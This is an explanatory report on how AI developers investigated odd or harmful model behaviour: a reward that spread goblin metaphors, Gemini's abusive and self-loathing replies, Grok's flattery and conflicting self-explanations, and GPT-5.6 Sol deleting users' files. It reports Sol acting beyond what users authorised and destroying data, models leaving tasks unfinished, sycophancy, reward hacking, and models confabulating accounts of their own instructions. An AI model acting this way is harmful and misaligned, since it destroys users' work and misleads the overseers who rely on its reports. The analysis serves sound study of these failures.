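The best evidence in the post-mortem concerns the word limit. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but when Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Outside measurements are harder to interpret. Nolan cites a security executive whose team measured a 47% fall in code quality, but also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

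Nine days before the post-mortem, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many users suspected Anthropic of saving scarce computing power. Anthropic admitted that demand had strained its infrastructure but denied degrading its models on purpose. It made all three changes to save time or tokens, which is consistent with a shortage but also with the reasons it gave. The denial is least convincing for the change in default effort, because the company's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort before it made the switch.

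### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in autumn 2025. The complaints had increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. On 31 October, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found several small issues but no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline.

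Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, so OpenAI removed it. Codex also lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarized a long conversation to make room for more, and this was happening in more sessions over time. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which could cause problems if something interrupted the second step. It also retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. A bug in token selection made some answers switch languages mid-sentence, much as Claude had inserted stray Thai words, but OpenAI estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

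OpenAI searched thoroughly, moving its employees onto the same setup as its customers, removing more than 60 optional software switches and sorting through over 100 reports a day. It also published the possible causes it had ruled out, including recent prompt changes, web search and two stray line breaks in the text sent to the model. Ruling these out makes the modest conclusion more believable, although OpenAI gave few measurements of the faults it found.

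It still missed at least one serious bug. From version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025, Codex removed certain settings before starting other programs on a user's computer. Programs use these settings to find fast mathematical libraries or the software for a graphics chip. Without them, some programs silently switched to much slower methods. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch, the user who traced the bug, measured one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.239 seconds without it. OpenAI credited him in its release notes in January 2026 and confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold.

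OpenAI's October tests had included the faulty versions, but the slowdown appeared only on computers with particular setups. The slowdown cannot have started the complaints, which were already increasing in mid-September. It may have contributed to later reports of slow tasks, since johnzfitch lists timeouts among its effects, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

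## Goblins in ChatGPT, November 2025 to April 2026

Soon after publishing its search for faults in Codex, OpenAI began investigating users' complaint that GPT-5.1, a ChatGPT model launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked how often ChatGPT repeated certain expressions. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. OpenAI later wrote that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% since the launch.

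The creatures appeared in metaphors and were mostly harmless. Users reported phrases such as "ovens are filthy little goblins" and "tragic little digital swamp creature", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI traced the habit to one reward and published much more of its evidence than it had for the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

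A 175% rise makes a word 2.75 times as common. If "goblin" had appeared in 4 of every 100,000 responses before the rise, it would appear in 11 after it, a change few users would notice. OpenAI did not publicly dismiss the habit as an edge case, but it decided internally that the numbers did not look "especially alarming", a judgment that also relied on how rare the word was.

OpenAI acknowledged that the habit may have been older than GPT-5.1. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that some users had noticed it for at least a year by April 2026. If so, GPT-5.1 made an existing habit more common.

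### Two-thirds of the goblins came from one setting

After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, mentions of the creatures became much more frequent. Gizmodo reported complaints from some users that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the words were especially common in ChatGPT's responses to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities that change its style and tone.

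The Nerdy system prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts OpenAI published do not mention goblins or any other creature.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other responses combined, a ratio calculated from the shares as (66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5).

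OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly. That is convincing, but the word's clustering in Nerdy conversations does not by itself show that training was the cause. The Nerdy prompt alone could have encouraged goblin metaphors, and people who chose Nerdy may have asked different questions.

The change over time makes both explanations less likely. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% (roughly fortyfold) under Nerdy, 737% under a personality called Quirky and 265% under Friendly, according to a chart OpenAI published. They fell under Efficient and Professional. Unless the Nerdy prompt or its users changed drastically between the two versions, most of the rise under Nerdy must have come from the model.

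### The reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word, all written during reinforcement learning. Because the task was the same, differences in users' interests could not explain why only some answers used the words.

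One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. For example, "a little goblin is eating the memory" might score slightly higher than "a process is using too much memory" as an explanation of a slow program.

The answers with creatures scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were, but it takes at least 21 to give this percentage (16 out of 21). If the words made no difference and each dataset were an independent coin toss, the answers with creatures would score higher in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance.

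OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage, but even a small one can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. If each round raised the odds of a goblin appearing by 5%, the odds would be about 40 times as high after 76 rounds.

It is less clear why the reward favoured these words. A creature metaphor is an easy way to sound playful, so a reward for playfulness would probably favour it. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the word itself may not have raised the score. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and rescoring the answers, but it did not report doing so. Mother Jones wrote that human evaluators had ranked the answers, but OpenAI did not say whether people or another model had produced the scores.

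### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

The reward could explain the goblin mentions in responses that used the Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt.

The rate of mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the prompt as without it. For example, if it had quadrupled from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.08% without it.

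Such spreading is plausible because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. Training that makes a goblin metaphor more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others, unless something teaches the model to treat the prompts differently. The Nerdy reward could not teach this because it did not score answers written without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI also described a feedback loop. When a playful answer containing "goblin" gets a high reward, the model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training. OpenAI then reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to write "goblin", including in answers that may later become examples. If the examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns the word as part of its ordinary style.

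The conclusion that the habit spread from Nerdy is inferred from two parallel trends. Another reward, or examples that already contained goblins, could have raised both rates. A stronger test would be to train the same model without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblins still increased elsewhere, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

The figures from ChatGPT itself are also hard to reconcile with equal growth. Mentions increased fortyfold under Nerdy but less than fourfold under Friendly, and they declined under Efficient and Professional. The prompts for those two plainer personalities may have suppressed metaphors in general, and answers written during training may differ from those users receive. OpenAI did not explain the difference.

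### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. In the example of 1,000 mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would then produce about 9 mentions at the ordinary rate instead of 667, reducing the total to about 342. OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of the model that reasons before it answers, and attributed it to the retirement. The retirement came close to testing the effect of removing the personality setting, but it did not test the effect of removing the reward, which had already shaped the model's weights.

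GPT-5.5, released in late April, never had a Nerdy setting. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy from the comparison. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and the model's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. The company also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

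OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. Both steps addressed the cause it had identified, but its explanation did not include the rate of goblin mentions for a model trained after these changes, so readers could not tell how well they had worked or which one mattered more.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI relied on an instruction instead. Its staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model there, and they added a line to the Codex system prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The line made an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question.

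The public learned of the instruction before OpenAI explained it, because the company had posted it on GitHub as part of Codex's open-source code. Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that it appeared twice. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduced a post by Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that developers usually keep such prompts short, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line.

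OpenAI's first public reactions were brief and partly joking. A Google employee posted a search of his chat logs showing that an assistant running on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction and denied that the company was doing it for publicity. Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI published its full explanation on 29 April, about six weeks after it retired the Nerdy personality.

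Along with its explanation, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction about goblins. Anyone with access could therefore run the same tasks with and without the instruction and count the mentions of creatures. This would measure how well the instruction works, but could not show what caused the mentions in the first place.

### Outside tests of the habit

An informal experiment, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, tried to get five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, to mention goblins. It asked each model simple questions ten times, with and without the Codex prompt. Without the prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in five of ten attempts when asked for a creature beginning with G, and the other four models never did. In open-ended answers about fantasy and adventure, also without the prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each, and the later models never did.

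The author thought these results counted against a training artefact and leaned slightly towards explaining them by a state that coding personas sometimes bring out. But the habit usually appeared in metaphors, and a one-word answer naming an animal has no room for one. Ten attempts are also too few to detect a rare habit.

The same post cited traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, as evidence that the habit was real. One commenter reported that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in every other reply after being told to use wry humour, although the commenter had praised the first mention. Both reports suggest the habit was real, and the second fits its link with playful styles, but neither tests OpenAI's account of the reward.

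### Other traits that spread in training

A separate OpenAI experiment on other traits makes the spread from Nerdy more plausible. Researchers mixed a small amount of training for beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, into a realistic reinforcement learning setup. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and did better on dozens of evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice. It improved even on subjects, tasks and grading methods that the training had not used, including when the training covered only one subject. Unlike the goblin investigation, the experiment included a control model trained with the same amount of computing power but without the training for these traits.

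A change in style can also affect accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on consequential tasks, and they confirmed users' false beliefs more often. Their scores on standard benchmarks held steady, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Wu and colleagues also found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models, so it is hard to say how unusual the goblins were.

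Rewards have produced other odd habits too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that began inserting stray non-English tokens, including a string of symbols mid-sentence, when trained to write stories with a reward based on their own checks of the text. It also reports that a small model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training with one reward method, but fell to 7.52 with another that compared answers in pairs and changed the training criteria in stages.

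Developers can also look for such habits during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties that researchers added while training a model to give supportive, clinical replies. These included penalties for restating the user's message in denser language (step 117), putting asides between em-dashes in nearly every clause (step 152), and volunteering that an exercise would not be a burden (step 167).

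## Alarming outputs with no published cause, or only a partial one

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins because software can count a word and the company could compare one model with the next. Many alarming outputs never got that kind of explanation. Google, OpenAI and xAI each responded to at least one with a few sentences that named a vague fault or blamed users. In July 2026, however, OpenAI partly explained why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files.

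### Three meanings of "never traced"

Some alarming outputs may have no published cause because there was no systematic cause to find. The software may have randomly picked an unlikely word and the model continued from it, with no particular instruction, reward or bug making such answers more likely. In other cases, the developer may not have looked for a cause, perhaps because a filter seemed good enough, or may have found one and kept it private to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or copycats.

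Chance could plausibly explain an alarming output from a product with so many users. If each request has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting an abusive answer, a chatbot that handles a billion requests a week will produce about one a week, and whoever gets it will probably post it.

A developer can test whether an abusive answer was a chance event by rerunning the same conversation many times on the same version of the model. If 500 of 10,000 reruns produce abusive answers, something in the conversation or the model is causing them. If none do, the true rate for that conversation is probably below 3 in 10,000, because a rate that high would produce at least one abusive answer about 95% of the time. The developer can also search its logs for similar answers to other users and check whether they cluster around one topic, setting or date. Outsiders can rarely do either, because they lack the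 logs and often the old model.

A dated list of tests and rejected explanations, like the one OpenAI published about Codex in 2025, is good evidence that a developer investigated a failure. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer found a cause and kept it private. The type of fix can offer a hint. A developer can add a filter without understanding the failure, but usually needs some diagnosis before changing a particular reward or set of training examples. Internal documents are better evidence, but they tend to become public only through reporters or courts, as Meta's chatbot standards did.

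### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. After a series of ordinary answers, it produced a paragraph of abuse in response to a true-or-false question about grandparents raising children. It called him "a burden on society" and ended, "Please die. Please." Gemini lets users publish a conversation through a link, so other people could read the whole exchange instead of relying on a screenshot.

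Google told CBS News that the message was an example of how language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses". It said the message had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

"Non-sensical" is a poor description of the message, which was grammatical, stayed on one theme and addressed a human reader. It did not resemble ChatGPT's gibberish that February, which OpenAI traced to its serving software. An arithmetic fault in such software would be unlikely to produce a coherent, contemptuous paragraph, so the problem was more probably in what the model had learned to write or in how it had processed the conversation.

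The homework may have contributed to the output. It dealt with the abuse of older people, so the conversation already contained a good deal of language about cruelty, and a model trained to continue text could have produced text in an abuser's voice. The published text contained no request for abuse, though some readers suspected that the student had hidden an instruction. The output may also have been due to chance.

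Google's action doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because a filter for messages urging people to die would work equally well whichever was true. Google did not publish a count of similar messages or any results from rerunning the conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether the company found nothing, did not look, or found a cause and kept it private.

### ChatGPT's "laziness" and the winter-break theory

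Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. When they asked for a complete program, it would write part of one and leave comments telling them to fill in the rest. On 7 December, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints through ChatGPT's account on X. It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix.

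An update made by 11 November could still have caused complaints that peaked in December. OpenAI added that a model could get worse on only some prompts, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. It had introduced a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, on 6 November.

Users suggested that ChatGPT might have learned from its training text that people write less and put off work in December, and begun to do the same. Its system prompt included the current date. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this "winter break" theory by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large in samples of that size.

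Ian Arawjo, a researcher who tried to reproduce the result with a sample of 80, found no significant difference, but a sample that size could easily miss a real one. Lynch's figures imply that the length of individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters, so even with 80 answers for each date, a true difference of 212 characters would reach the usual threshold for significance only a little more than half the time.

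A larger test could have settled whether the date affected length, but it would not have explained the complaints. An answer that is 5% shorter may be just as complete, while users were describing programs with whole functions missing. A better experiment would count unfinished programs under different dates, then run the same tasks on the version of GPT-4 from before November. If the older version also left work unfinished in "December", the date would be a plausible cause. If it finished the work whatever the date, the new model would be the more likely cause.

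On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released another preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which it said was intended to reduce "laziness", meaning cases where the model left tasks unfinished. It did not publish a cause or say how often the model left answers unfinished before and after the change. OpenAI may have known the cause, or it may have trained the model on more examples of completed work, which would help whatever the cause was.

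### Grok's praise of Musk

In November 2025, within days of xAI releasing Grok 4.1, Grok's account on X began posting exaggerated praise of Elon Musk. It said he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and had one of the greatest minds in history. Musk wrote on 20 November that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means writing requests meant to trick a model into giving answers it should not give.

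Once the first answers had spread, some users certainly were baiting Grok, competing to find the most ridiculous contest that it would say Musk could win. But whether Musk or James is fitter is a straightforward question, and a sound model should choose James, the professional athlete.

Musk also did not explain why Grok flattered only him. If leading questions were enough to produce the flattery, the same questions about another rich executive should have produced similar praise. xAI published no such comparison, though it would be easy to make by asking each question several hundred times with only the name changed. If Grok praised Musk far more than the others, that would suggest a cause in its instructions, training or retrieved posts.

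Grok 4 had searched for Musk's opinions in July, which was already a reason to suspect a cause specific to him. In November, The Verge found that when asked outside X, Grok said James had the better physique. This suggests that the X bot had different instructions or read different posts, although a single answer could also differ by chance.

xAI's own model card for Grok 4.1 had reported more sycophancy than the card for Grok 4. This could support Musk's account, because a model that readily agrees with users is easier to lead. It would also make the model partly responsible. Musk had blamed users in July too, three days before xAI disclosed that its own software had put old instructions into Grok's prompt. This time no fuller explanation followed, and the account deleted many of the posts that outsiders would have needed to count.

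### Gemini's self-loathing and the experiments on Gemma

Users who had asked Google's Gemini to fix programs posted replies in which it gave up, called itself a failure and repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. In August 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google DeepMind, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. A spokesperson later said that it affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that updates had already partly addressed it.

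Repetition loops are a familiar fault in language models. Each time a model repeats a phrase, it has another example to continue from, which can make the next repetition more likely. This explains the length of the replies but not their subject, since a model stuck in a loop could just as easily repeat a line of code or a polite apology.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, investigated where such language comes from. They tested nine models, including Gemini and Gemma, a family of smaller models that Google lets anyone download and modify. They gave each model tasks, many of them impossible number puzzles, and rejected every answer for up to eight turns. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration.

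Gemma and Gemini were the only families whose responses showed marked distress. In the eight-turn puzzles, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models from other families. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiraled into self-criticism, apologizing for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle, but it stayed coherent, while Gemma sometimes became incoherent, with capital letters and emoticons.

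Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Google, and Anthropic's Claude scored the replies. As a check, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rescore 260 of them, and 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

To find out when the habit arose, the researchers compared "base" models, which have had only pre-training, with the finished versions. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers gave each model the beginning of a reply and had it write the rest. When the opening was neutral, the finished Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6% of its continuations, and base Gemma did so in 2%. The rate was 0% for the finished versions of two other open models, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

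The base models of all three families behaved similarly, so Gemma's post-training had amplified the distress, while the post-training of the other two had reduced it. The neutral openings came from only ten conversations, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect. Without access to Google's training data or intermediate model versions, Soligo and colleagues could not say which part of post-training was responsible.

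The researchers did find a fix, which was to train Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one calm and one frustrated in each pair, to prefer the calm ones. Across all their tests, including questions unrelated to numbers, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the model's mathematics and reasoning scores did not drop. The retrained model still recovered poorly once it was already expressing distress. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations remained highly frustrated.

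*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) used the same method on Gemma for up to 20 turns and told the model it could type a command to delete itself. Gemma never used the command in control conversations where the user did not reject its answers. Repeated rejection is therefore a well-supported trigger for Gemma.

These results make a similar cause in Gemini plausible. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, and both react to repeated failure in a way that other companies' models do not. A programming tool that keeps reporting failed tests also resembles a user who rejects every answer. But the comparison before and after post-training covered only Gemma, because Google has not released Gemini's base models. In Gemini, the behaviour could have arisen at a different stage.

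The "looping bug" explanation could still be accurate but incomplete. Post-training may have made Gemini likely to criticize itself after a failure, and looping may then have turned one self-critical line into a page of them. Google's partial fix shows that somebody investigated, but the findings have not been published. Google could test the training explanation by comparing its base models with their post-trained versions, and the looping explanation by measuring how often Gemini insults itself after failures when the software prevents repeated phrases.

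### GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026. A day later, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol, the largest of them, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Sol had been cleaning up in Codex's Ultra mode, which lets it start other agents to share the work. One of those agents reportedly got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that erases a folder and everything in it.

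Days later, the software developer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his entire production database. He added that this had "never happened to me before with any other model", according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, gave OpenAI's explanation on 16 July, in a statement Willison (2026) quoted. The company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that deletions most commonly happened under three conditions:

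- The user had turned on full-access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox, which limits the files it can reach, and without automatic review of risky actions.
- The model tried to change a setting called `$HOME` in order to create a temporary folder.
- The model then made "an honest mistake" and deleted the folder that `$HOME` normally refers to.

On most Macs and Linux computers, `$HOME` stands for the folder that holds nearly all of a user's files. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how the mix-up happened, but the model may have set `$HOME` to a temporary folder while running a test, and that setting would have lasted only for that command. When the model later told the computer to delete `$HOME`, meaning the temporary folder, the name would have referred to the user's real files again.

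Sottiaux also said that deletions happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), which quotes InfoWorld's report. He gave no rate. He described the problem as limited to an unprotected mode, but conceded that Codex should not behave this way even there. He promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

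The `$HOME` explanation fits Shumer's loss well. It fits Lemos's less well, because a mistake about a temporary folder would destroy a production database only if the database was stored in the user's home folder or controlled by something there. "Most commonly" allows for other causes, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* went further and reported that the deletions "almost always" occurred under these conditions.

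In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone using an earlier model, GPT-5.4, reports asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project. They say it started deleting the whole drive and destroyed 700 GB. Nobody has verified the report, but if it is accurate, it suggests a wider problem, because Codex could already delete far more than a user intended before Sol existed.

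OpenAI had published warning signs before the public release. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 26 June, found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. The company had replayed its employees' programming sessions up to a certain point, let each model continue with simulated tools, and used another model to grade the severity of the results. Sol more often reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

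In a real session, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was part of the reason, and noted that system prompts urging persistence could strengthen the effect. It advised users to supervise the model's programming work, especially on long tasks.

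OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, estimated from the card's chart that Sol circumvented restrictions at level 3 in about 0.25% of cases, or one in 400, and called this "actually kind of a lot". At that rate, a programmer who gives Sol 20 tasks a day should expect one such action about every 20 working days. Mowshowitz also pointed out that users increasingly do not supervise the work, since not having to is much of the appeal.

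Both readings are defensible, because a single task is very unlikely to go badly wrong but heavy use makes an eventual failure likely. The figure may be too high for ordinary customers, because OpenAI's staff often use the highest reasoning effort, where the company suspected the problem was worse. It also counts circumvented restrictions rather than deletions, so it cannot show how often Sol erased people's files.

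OpenAI measured this more directly by planting a user's changes among the files to see whether a model would overwrite them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and Sol 0.83, so the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%. On a combined measure that also required the model to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. OpenAI concluded that Sol "remains strong" at avoiding overwrites, while Mowshowitz called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". The test deliberately creates chances to overwrite a user's work, so neither percentage describes everyday use.

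The same passage contains a possible cause that Sottiaux did not mention in his statement. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it dropped those instructions and tried to train the caution into the model. If the training did not fully replace the instructions, Sol would be more likely to take risky shortcuts of any kind, including careless deletions. One of the first remedies Sottiaux announced was a change to Codex's developer message, which gives the model instructions much as a system prompt does.

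The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* directly linked the deletions to the system card's warning that Sol might act destructively when it should ask. The link is reasonable but unproven. Sol knowingly chose three other virtual machines that the user had not named. In the `$HOME` cases, it apparently meant to delete something harmless but got the location wrong. Asking first would prevent both problems, but training a model to respect a user's wishes would not necessarily stop it from confusing two folders.

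OpenAI's repairs mostly guarded against harmful deletions rather than fixing their cause. A version of Codex released on 16 July blocked more forms of the forced-deletion command, according to Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026). Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), drawing on The Decoder's coverage, reports that by 20 August OpenAI had also made Codex check the target of a deletion before carrying it out. On 6 August, Codex was still running the July version of Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), so OpenAI had not by then retrained the model that Codex users had.

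A check on the target should protect a home folder whatever leads the model to delete it, so its success would reveal little about the cause. OpenAI could learn more by giving GPT-5.5 and Sol the same cleanup tasks, with and without the old cautionary instructions. Both models would run on disposable computers, with full access and no target check. If Sol deleted the wrong folder more often than GPT-5.5 only when the instructions were missing, their removal would be a systematic cause. If both models did so equally often, the fault would lie in how Codex handles temporary folders or in a weakness the models share.

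## What chatbots said about their own instructions

OpenAI could use logs, tests and earlier models to investigate why GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files. Users usually have only the chatbot to consult, so they ask it why it misbehaved. It nearly always gives a fluent answer, and reporters have sometimes printed such answers as evidence or as company statements. The value of an answer depends largely on whether the model could have found it in the text it was given.

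### What a model can read

The system prompt comes before the conversation, so a model can repeat it much as it can repeat a user's question. A visitor to the hypothetical library's website could ask the chatbot for its instructions and get back the line about four-digit numbers. The model can also quote web pages or posts added by retrieval.

The model has no record of which reward or example changed its weights during training. It also can't inspect the software that runs it, earlier system prompts or the messages in which employees discussed a change. If a user asks about these things, the model will still write something plausible, and its answer often follows the question's assumption, such as that someone ordered the behavior or that a bug caused it.

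A model may quote an instruction correctly but be unable to explain its effect. The library's chatbot could quote its instruction about years without identifying it as the cause of its wrong answer about room 1650. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, a researcher told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts".

### "Instructed by my creators"

On 14 May 2025, while Grok was still inserting "white genocide" into unrelated replies, an X user asked it whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spread misinformation. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) reports that Grok gave an equivocal answer about Kennedy and then wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real."

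The same day, CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to discuss the subject. Grok answered that it "appears I was instructed" to do so, and reporters got similar answers using several accounts, according to CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). In a longer answer to Fortune, printed in Nolan and Smith's *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (2025), Grok wrote that the instruction "conflicted with my core design" and that the problem had since been fixed.

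By Thursday morning, Grok was telling CNBC that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". The Present Age (2025) printed another answer, in which Grok attributed the replies to "an over-weighted subset of training data" and denied that xAI had given it a directive.

xAI's statement late on Thursday, which blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, supported Grok's first account and contradicted the one about training data. The denial to CNBC may have a simple explanation. If xAI had removed the instruction by Thursday morning, the model could no longer read it, and it had no memory of Wednesday's prompt. Its answer could then have been accurate about Thursday's prompt while revealing nothing about Wednesday's.

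Grok's answers on Wednesday may also have drawn partly on its instructions and partly on guesswork. CNBC noted that they cited X posts and news reports about Grok's behaviour. From these, Grok inferred "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data" and named Musk's influence as the likely source. The answers therefore partly repeated public speculation, which readers could mistake for inside information.

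### Conflicting reasons for a suspension

On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. X gave no official explanation, but Grok gave several:

- It had made "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed, according to a reply quoted by Gizmodo (2025).
- It had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Gizmodo could not verify screenshots of this answer, but NDTV (2025) reproduced a similar post from Grok's account.
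- There had been no suspension, and it was "fully operational and unsuspended on X".

The denial again shows how a model can confuse the present with the past. Grok was right that its account was active when it answered, since a suspended account can't post, but it wrongly concluded that the suspension had never happened.

Grok told an AFP reporter that a July update had made it "more engaging" and less "politically correct", which had led to blunt remarks about Gaza. This explanation resembles the old instructions xAI described in its apology for the antisemitic posts, so the model may have assembled it from news about that earlier scandal. Grok also wrote that "Musk and xAI are censoring me", according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025).

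Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in dismissing the story about Gaza, and he did not specify the error. But his second claim was probably right, because X's reasons for suspending an account would not normally be in the model's input.

### An apology written on request

Around the end of December 2025, X users were asking Grok to alter photos of real people, some of them children, so that they appeared in underwear or bikinis. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) quoted a post from Grok saying that there were "isolated cases" of such images and that improvements were under way.

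Reuters attributed the words to Grok, but others treated them as the company's. The Daily Beast presented them as an admission by X in its headline, *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. CBS News quoted a critic who objected to "xAI saying" that the cases were isolated. xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies" when CBS asked it for comment.

In a separate post, the well-known apology, Grok wrote that it deeply regretted generating a sexualized image of two young girls on 28 December. That post did not contain the phrase "isolated cases". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". When users asked instead for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels". User Mag listed The Guardian, Newsweek and Ars Technica among the outlets that had quoted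 Grok as apologizing.

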